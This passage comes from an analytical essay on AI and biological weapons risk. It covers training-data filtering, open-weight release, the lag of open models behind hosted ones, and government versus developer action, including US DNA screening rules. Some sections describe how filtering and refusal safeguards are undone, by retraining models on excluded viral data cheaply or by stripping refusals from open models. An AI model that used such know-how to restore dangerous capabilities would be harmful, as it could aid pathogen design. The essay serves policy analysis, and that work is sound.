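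Results from a commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without that cut, and found that gpt-oss's biology scores were no lower than its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. But removing a broad field also removes more of what legitimate biologists want from a model. Companies rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so outsiders can't tell why one attempt worked and another did not.

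### Biological design tools

Filtering matters even more for biological design tools, which work directly with DNA or protein sequences. A language model can explain a laboratory method, whereas a design tool can predict what a mutation will do or propose a new sequence. These tools help scientists develop medicines, but they could also help a skilled person design a more dangerous pathogen. They are smaller than the leading language models, and their makers usually publish the weights. Only around 3% of the roughly 375 tools Epoch AI surveyed in early 2025 had any safeguards.

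Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all forms of life, is one of the exceptions. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open also excluded a large set of viral proteins.

Outsiders soon tested whether these exclusions would last. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Black and colleagues, who improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by retraining it on the kind of viral genomes its developers had excluded. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the lost ability came back. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also questioned whether filtering would hold against determined users. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering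 in Bio-Foundation Models*, their BioRiskEval tests cover retraining and check for dangerous knowledge that persists inside a filtered model. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering out niche scientific topics is not a durable safeguard.

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and Oxford, solved the comparison problem by training both versions themselves. They built protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered ones improved only 36% as much. Both improved equally on non-viral proteins. The 36% is an average, and the effect of filtering varied a lot by virus family. At the largest size, most of the loss was in retroviruses, and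 some other families showed almost none.

The team then retrained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. Restoring average performance took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model tested. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a real obstacle for much larger models. These tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that translates into the ability to cause harm.

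Excluding data from training therefore gives little protection on its own when the same data is freely available elsewhere. But the models learned little about a viral family unless they were trained on data from it. If scientists controlled access to the most dangerous new data, neither the original developer nor anyone retraining the model would have it. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so these controls would mainly help with future discoveries.

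### What openness is worth

With so little protection left, the case for publishing a capable model depends on the benefits, some of which are large. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need the weights, and the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent safety researchers examine a model close to the state of the art. Outsiders can check a developer's claims without asking permission or running into filters like those that hampered tests of Fable 5. Hospitals can keep patient records on their own machines, and developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Legitimate biologists can also turn to an open model when a hosted one refuses to help them.

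Much of the technology industry supports this view. In July 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which praises open weights for widening access and increasing competition. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous.

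The argument about defenders is strongest in cybersecurity. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. In biology, however, a defender who learns of a new threat can't install a patch. Anthropic supports open weights for models without dangerous abilities and opposes a ban, but it worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and many of the letter's signatories profit from open ones. But Anthropic has the better argument on biology, because vaccines and treatments still have to be tested and manufactured, however good the defenders' models are.

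Greenblatt accepts that the danger is large but still thinks publishing the weights may be worth it. He guesses that open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models existed only with strong safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19.

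He weighs these deaths against the risk that people lose control of far more powerful AI systems, which he estimated at roughly 30%. Open weights let people outside the companies do safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks this probably reduces the risk of losing control by enough to outweigh the deaths. He still would not campaign for such releases, because the deaths, which he calls "a large tax in blood", seem much more certain than the benefit.

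The conclusion depends on how much safety research needs the most capable open models. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing only small models would preserve most of the research benefit and avoid much of the danger. Greenblatt answered that researchers would use larger models as their tools improved, but conceded that the benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to hosted models. Another reader doubted the estimated death toll because terrorists rarely seem to choose the most destructive method available. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

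Greenblatt expected open weights to become more clearly harmful once models could significantly speed up research on biological weapons. A year later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could probably do that for an expert team. So even if his argument justifies publishing a model like those of 2025, it gives little support to publishing one like Mythos 5.

### Publishing in stages

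Several researchers have looked for options between full publication and none. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject the choice between "open" and "closed" for advanced models. The most detailed proposal is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to cause harm. The developer publishes the weights.
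- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further protections. The developer offers the model as a hosted service, gives vetted researchers access, or lets approved users download it.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line that the developer considers unacceptable, such as one for biological threats. The developer suspends the release.

Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, whose ability to find and exploit security flaws worried the company. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave access first to selected security partners, then to the wider public through its hosted service, and published the weights last. This was a change from GLM-5.2, for which it had published no safety framework.

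Staged release lets a developer discover a problem while it can still change its plans. In cybersecurity, even a two-week delay gives defenders time to fix some flaws. Such a short delay does much less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop a vaccine or improve DNA synthesis screening worldwide in that time. Restricting downloads to approved users could last longer, but every approved user would have a complete copy, and one leak like Stable Diffusion's would make the model public.

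A developer could instead permanently publish a less dangerous version. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic have worked on a training method that concentrates knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. The public could then download the reduced model, while vetted scientists used the complete one on the developer's computers. As with a model trained on filtered data, someone could try to train the missing knowledge back in, so the public version's safety would depend on how much that costs for a full-size model.

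## How long does one developer's restraint delay access elsewhere?

The fourth premise is that the denial of access lasts long enough to matter. Restricting a hosted model keeps its abilities from the people turned away only until someone else offers an equally capable model with fewer restrictions. The most likely substitute is an open-weight model, so researchers track the open-weight lag, the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

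### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates the lag with an index that combines each model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This standard is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it is plausibly as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models seem to have fallen slightly further behind.

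For cyberattack skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for the leading open models of mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

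The lag also depends on when hosted models last made a big jump. AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would match the large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. After such a jump, the lag grows by a month every month until an open model catches up, and nobody knows how long the lag will be until then.

The published estimates probably understate how far behind open models are. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch can't include models that lack enough public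 results.

### The missing measure for biology

None of these figures measures biology relevant to weapons. Epoch's index covers general ability, and AISI says its cyber results don't support inferences about other abilities. Nobody appears to have published a similar series for biological risk, so the lag in biology has to be estimated from scattered comparisons.

The most useful comparison is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in August 2025, less than four months after the company released o3. The version that Wallace and colleagues had retrained to be dangerous roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests but mostly trailed it on OpenAI's own. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the gap between open and hosted models at only about a percentage point. When all the leading models score nearly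 the same on a test, their scores can't show how many months separate them.

The Next Web reports that in 2026 SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

The delay is hard to measure precisely, as the Virology Capabilities Test shows. OpenAI's best score has risen by roughly 0.9 points a month since April 2025. At that pace, an open model three points behind would be about three months behind. But a score on 322 questions has a standard error of nearly three points, so a difference that small could be chance. If hosted models also stop improving on these tests, as SecureBio's mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest they might, open models will catch up without improving any faster.

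Three to seven months is a reasonable guess from this evidence for the lag in biology test scores. A novice may then need more time to find an open model, get it running and learn to use it well.

### What shortens the lag

Distillation lets a company skip some of the work of developing a model by training its own on the answers of a rival's model, which it can collect through ordinary accounts or resellers. The rival can limit this by restricting who can use its model, and a filter that blocks answers about weapons also keeps them out of the copied data. But the copy may still acquire general skills in reasoning and planning, which the company that trained it can combine with biology learned from published papers.

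Stealing a model's weights ends the delay for the thief. A state might be able to steal them, as Anthropic acknowledged for Mythos 5, but it would have good reasons to keep the stolen model secret, so theft would shorten the delay more for state programmes than for novices. A public leak, like Stable Diffusion's, would end the delay for everyone.

Rivals can also learn from published methods, or just from the news that something works. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous abilities, argues that there is little "secret sauce" left and that other developers can usually match a leading model within months.

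Falling costs then let more people use what developers have published. In AISI's network attack, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. So even when a newly published model needs a data centre, that requirement only temporarily keeps its abilities from ordinary users.

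*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats each of these routes as a separate chance per month of obtaining a substitute, and these chances add up. Suppose an adversary has three independent routes, each of which would take 12 months on average alone. In the model, the average wait until the first one succeeds is four months, and closing one route completely would lengthen it only to six. A developer that prevents all distillation may therefore gain less time than it expects.

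### What lengthens it

The main constraint on open-weight developers is computing power. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The difference in computing capacity helps explain this lag.

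American chip controls are one cause of this shortage, and the US government has recently tightened them. Chinese companies could previously use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have needed a US licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

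By a rough calculation, a company that went from releasing a model every six months to every 12 months would add three months to its average lag, even if each release were as close to the leading models as before. The average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. The overall open-weight lag would grow by less if Z.ai, DeepSeek or an American company released a strong model in the meantime. The rule is too new for its effect to have been measured, and it is evidence of what governments, rather than developers, can do to lengthen the lag.

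Funding may become another constraint. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have trouble raising money, perhaps by the end of the year, and that their models would show the effect three to nine months later. However, CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July, which suggests that it was not short of investors that summer.

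### What a few months are worth

A delay helps most if defenders can finish their work before it ends. Suppose they need T months to put protections in place after a dangerous ability first appears, and the open-weight lag is L months. If the first developer releases its model without restrictions, people are exposed for T months. If every developer with such a model restricts it perfectly until an open-weight model catches up, people are exposed for T minus L months, or not at all if L is longer than T. With T = 12 and L = 4, restraint cuts the unprotected period from 12 months to 8.

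| Time defences need | Unprotected with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag | With a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | 0 |
| 36 months | 32 months | 29 months | 24 months |

Twelve months is an optimistic value of T for biology. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, with enormous funding and a single known target, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Defences against a range of possible agents would probably take years, in which case a four-month delay removes only a small part of the exposure.

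The calculation also assumes that defenders start work the day the ability appears, that the restricted model does not leak, and that restraint does not slow the defenders down. The last assumption may be wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that suppressing capability indiscriminately also deprives defenders of its benefits. If restricting a model for four months also delayed the defences by four months, the restriction would gain nothing.

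Cutting the period of exposure by a third does not necessarily prevent a third of the attacks. An impulsive person may lose interest or get caught during the four-month delay, but a patient one can wait for the open model and still have eight months before the defences are ready. The delay therefore works best against the people least likely to finish a long project anyway. It still helps against patient people, because it leaves them less time to fail, learn from the failure and try again.

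### Why the number of developers matters

The calculation so far assumes that every developer with the dangerous ability holds back. Suppose instead that n developers have it, and that each has a 2% chance per month of releasing it without restrictions, perhaps because a new chief executive disagrees with the policy or the company needs customers. The chance that all of them hold back for m months is 0.98^(n × m).

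A policy of restraint that looks reliable at each company can be unreliable across the industry, because the chance that every developer holds back falls as the number of developers grows. One developer has a 92% chance of holding back for four months. The chance that all of them do is 67% for five developers and 45% for ten. Over a full year, these chances fall to 30% and 9%.

These figures assume that all the developers have the ability from the start, that their chances of release are equal and constant, and that each decides independently. The 2% is only an illustration. Real developers influence one another. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that none would release within four months would be 92%, the same as for one developer. If their choices only partly matched, the chance would fall between 92% and the figure for independent developers. This is the mathematical case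 for coordination, although coordinated developers could also all release at once.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The members judge the consequences separately and make honest mistakes. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic member effectively decides.

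Suppose that publishing a model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 58% with five developers and 82% with ten, even if none of them is greedy or careless. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that developers in this position share their evidence, decide as a group, or require much more confidence than usual before acting alone.

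The unilateralist's curse applies more to published weights than to hosted access, because if one developer mistakenly decides to publish, everyone gets access whatever the other developers decide. But the argument does not show that a given release is harmful. The curse can also work in reverse, when any one member of a group can veto a good action. If ten developers all withhold a model that would have done more good than harm, they have also made a mistake, though they can usually correct it.

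### Delay or resilience

Some researchers think trying to deny access is the wrong strategy, even if it delays access by a few months. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, argues that the first model to reach a given ability is expensive to build, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Restricting that ability would then mean controlling more and more companies, and eventually ordinary computers. Governments would need increasingly intrusive powers and would probably fail anyway.

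Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider non-proliferation brittle because a single leak or uncooperative developer can defeat it. They argue that non-proliferation also concentrates AI in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone, and leaves fewer people able to work on defences. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent and survive misuse where the harm would occur. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA can check orders regardless of which model the customer used.

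Building resilience takes time, which delay provides. Toner largely agrees. She calls the months between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use them to prepare. AISI also describes the open-weight lag as time to prepare. The disagreement is about whether restriction should be lasting or temporary, and at current lags no developer can make it last by itself. Adler, who is more alarmed, also thinks one company's precautions can't be enough because others will soon have the same abilities, and he wants mandatory testing and international agreements.

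Commey adds that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. At the paper's assumed baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for an ordinary defender, so restriction gives these adversaries an advantage over defenders. But in the paper's model, opportunists, who would never look for a substitute, are delayed the most. The rates are not estimated from data, and each of the paper's four release policies, from controlled access to unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions.

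This problem is probably less serious in biology than in software. Thousands of small teams maintain the world's software, and many of them would not qualify for a restricted programme. Fewer organisations make vaccines, screen DNA orders or monitor outbreaks, and a developer could vet most of them. In biology, restriction most delays novices, who have the most to gain from a model's help and the fewest alternatives. Delay does little against a state. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that makes the same distinction: cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred.

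### Who is using the time

The clearest example of a developer using the delay comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September, about five months later, GLM-5.3's weights were public, and Anthropic judged that the model could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Exclusive access to this type of ability had ended, although GLM-5.3 was not necessarily equal to Mythos Preview.

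Users are protected from a software flaw only once they have installed the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, thought AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Political infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing governments' preparations.

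Evidence that anyone has used the time well is harder to find in biology. The delay that began when Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 has probably ended already. Only two months later, an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Epoch's general index. The index doesn't measure biology, so Qwen may have been less useful to a weapon-maker. But if the two were similarly useful and defences needed 12 months, the unprotected period would have lasted until May 2026 even if defenders had started in May 2025.

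Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted life scientists early access to strong models. Most of their work is ordinary research and drug development, which may eventually produce useful defences, but neither company appears to have published a count comparable to Glasswing's tally of problems found. A vaccine programme also can't finish a defence in five months, as a software team can. In Commey's model, if a defence takes a year on average to deploy, its completion time varies widely, and public release follows after four months, defenders have about a one in four chance of finishing before the release and before a sophisticated adversary has a substitute.

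Developers could improve those odds by warning defenders sooner, without withholding a model for longer. A company usually has a model for some time before announcing it, and Adler mentions rumours that OpenAI had something like o1 for months. If the company told health agencies and DNA suppliers about a dangerous ability three months before release, and they started work then, the unprotected period in the 12-month example would fall from eight months to five.

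## Can developers act faster than governments?

A government could order any of the restrictions on hosted models described so far, and they would work just as well. The fifth premise, that developers can act sooner, is a reason to rely on them anyway. Shaw, Herzog and Potter base this claim on the pacing problem.

The pacing problem arises because technology changes faster and faster while legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to revise their rules and courts are slow to decide cases. As a result, outdated rules cover some new technologies and no rules cover others. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, feared it could cause a runaway reaction and asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop scientists from switching it on. The court refused to issue a temporary order, and a spokesperson said deciding the full case could take several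 years.

People who look to developers rather than governments argue that developers see a model's new abilities before anyone else does and can restrict access to them without anyone's permission.

Officials often learn about a model's new abilities from the company that built it. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the Trump administration had dismissed AI safety until Anthropic began briefing it on Mythos in spring 2026. But a developer knows only its own models well. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models from several companies, so they are better able to notice when a rival has caught up. Governments also know more about weapons, which is why Anthropic needed the National Nuclear Security Administration's help to build its nuclear filter.

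### Company decisions and AI laws

Developers have made several important decisions within days or weeks. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 on the day it released the model. OpenAI corrected the refusal fault in GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio reported its first findings. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it worked on the safeguards. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in about two months.

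Legislatures took much longer to pass the first laws that bind these companies on weapons risk:

| Law | Proposed | Duties apply from | Months taken | Can a regulator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 | Not in advance, but the European Commission can demand a withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | No |
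| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | No |

If open-weight models trail leading models by four to seven months, even California's law took longer than open-weight developers need to catch up. A legislature that started work the day a dangerous model appeared would probably finish too late to affect who could get a model that capable.

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signatories must always assess four risks, including CBRN, and are expected to send the Commission a safety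 report on each model around the time of its release. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Developers do not need permission to release a model in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could work well against a hosted model but would do little about an open-weight one, because the Commission would usually act after the release, when people could already have downloaded the weights.

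California's law mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The risks include expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

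New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. From January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

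These laws largely turn the companies' own procedures into legal duties. Companies acted first. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, more than two years before California's law took effect. Under that law, a company can still rewrite its policy, but it must publish and explain the change, and the state can fine it for breaking the version in force.

Comparing dates also flatters companies, because a company's decision covers only its own models. The legislative news service Legis1 (2026) concluded that industry had moved faster than government on biosecurity. It cited OpenAI's governance framework from May, OpenAI's prizes of up to $50,000 for finding ways past ChatGPT's biology safeguards, and a policy proposal that Anthropic published in June. The companies acted quickly, but none of these measures binds a competitor. A fair comparison would measure how long it takes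 to get every developer of a dangerous model to adopt the same precaution. Companies have not yet done this, so they have no completion date to compare with the laws, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without having published a safety framework for it.

### Treaties on a five-year cycle

Treaties are even slower. The countries that belong to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty review it about every five years, and they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. An earlier draft of the final document called for humans to keep control of nuclear weapon systems at all times, and for states to reduce the risks that AI adds. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the 21 May draft dropped both calls and kept only a general mention of discussions about emerging technologies. Russia alone had opposed the text on AI in nuclear command and control, according to *The Bomb Wins Again*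 (Rauf, 2026).

The next day the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a major reason was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. This was the third review conference in a row to fail, and the next is in 2031. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, argues that the treaty works less well without an agreed document, because its strength depends on states continuing to invest in it.

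This episode is weaker evidence for the pacing problem than it seems. The conference failed over Iran and other long-running disputes unrelated to the speed of AI. The deleted text was about machines in the chain of command for nuclear weapons and would not have affected who could use a commercial chatbot. The episode does show that a body that meets every five years and needs everyone's agreement is a poor place to make rules for products that change every few months.

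The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators worked for years on a system of checks until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw this as a chance for progress if the convention's members changed their approach.

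Biological weapons programs are difficult to inspect for because the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, recalls in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that early attempts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has an international inspectorate, so slow treaties can produce real controls where inspectors have something to count.

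### When governments move quickly

Governments are slow to create new powers but can use existing ones very quickly. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to it. Less than five hours after the order arrived, nobody could use the model. None of the developers' decisions described above took effect much faster.

Export rules can also change quickly. The US Commerce Department issued November's rule on chips in foreign data centres as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments.

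Government agencies can arrange to test models without a new law. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, test their models before and after release. Officials can therefore see a new ability before the public does, which reduces the developers' advantage of seeing it first. But the agreements are voluntary, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI tests in both the United States and China as new and mostly without common standards. It also points out that models keep changing after deployment as developers update them and users discover new abilities.

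An alarmed government can also change its position within weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that by early May the administration was considering requiring a government review before new models are released, although it had previously mocked such concerns.

The pacing problem therefore applies mainly to writing rules. A legislature can't respond to each new model, but it can give an agency standing power to do so, as the EU has done. The European Court of Human Rights could not decide the collider case quickly, but it could have issued a temporary order before the collider started if the evidence had persuaded it.

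But quick government action can be crude. The order on Fable 5 concerned only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access for 19 days. A developer knows its own system better and might have found a narrower fix.

### Controls that only governments can impose

Governments also have powers that no AI developer has. They can compel every developer in their territory to comply, including the least careful one, whose decision matters most when several companies' models have the same dangerous ability. They control fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. They can also search a laboratory and prosecute the people in it. Anthropic could only ban the researchers it was worried about, and the operator of one banned network was back within days.

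US biosecurity law also has large gaps. According to a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report, summarised by Legis1 (2026), the only federal law that enforces biosafety and biosecurity is the one that authorises the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Other oversight relies on guidance and self-governance.

A legal requirement to screen DNA synthesis orders would probably be the most useful addition. Screening happens when someone tries to turn a plan into physical material, so it can catch even people who used an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

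The US government has been working on DNA synthesis screening since 2010, when it published voluntary guidance for suppliers. An executive order later made the guidance a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The resulting framework came out in April 2024, according to the US health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

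The office missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote in a letter that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. That month, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The White House issued its policy on 5 November 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order.

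This delay matters more than most release decisions. One developer's restraint probably gains about four to seven months before open-weight models catch up, and the government's delay on a single rule was two to four times as long.

The new policy is considerably stronger than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out the main duties:

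- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who each customer is, report any orders that the software flags, and store their records for eight years or longer.
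- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST itself will also attack the screening systems to find weaknesses, so the government will no longer have to rely on suppliers' assurances that their checks work. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*.

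The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only people who take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Terrorist groups are unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy will stop them only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Some suppliers may do so to avoid running two systems, but nothing requires them to. NTI adds that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration could revise the policy.

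Other experts in 王's account raise further problems. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague and thinks the minimum length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the rules on benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back machines already in laboratories, but they don't have to. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Endy doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

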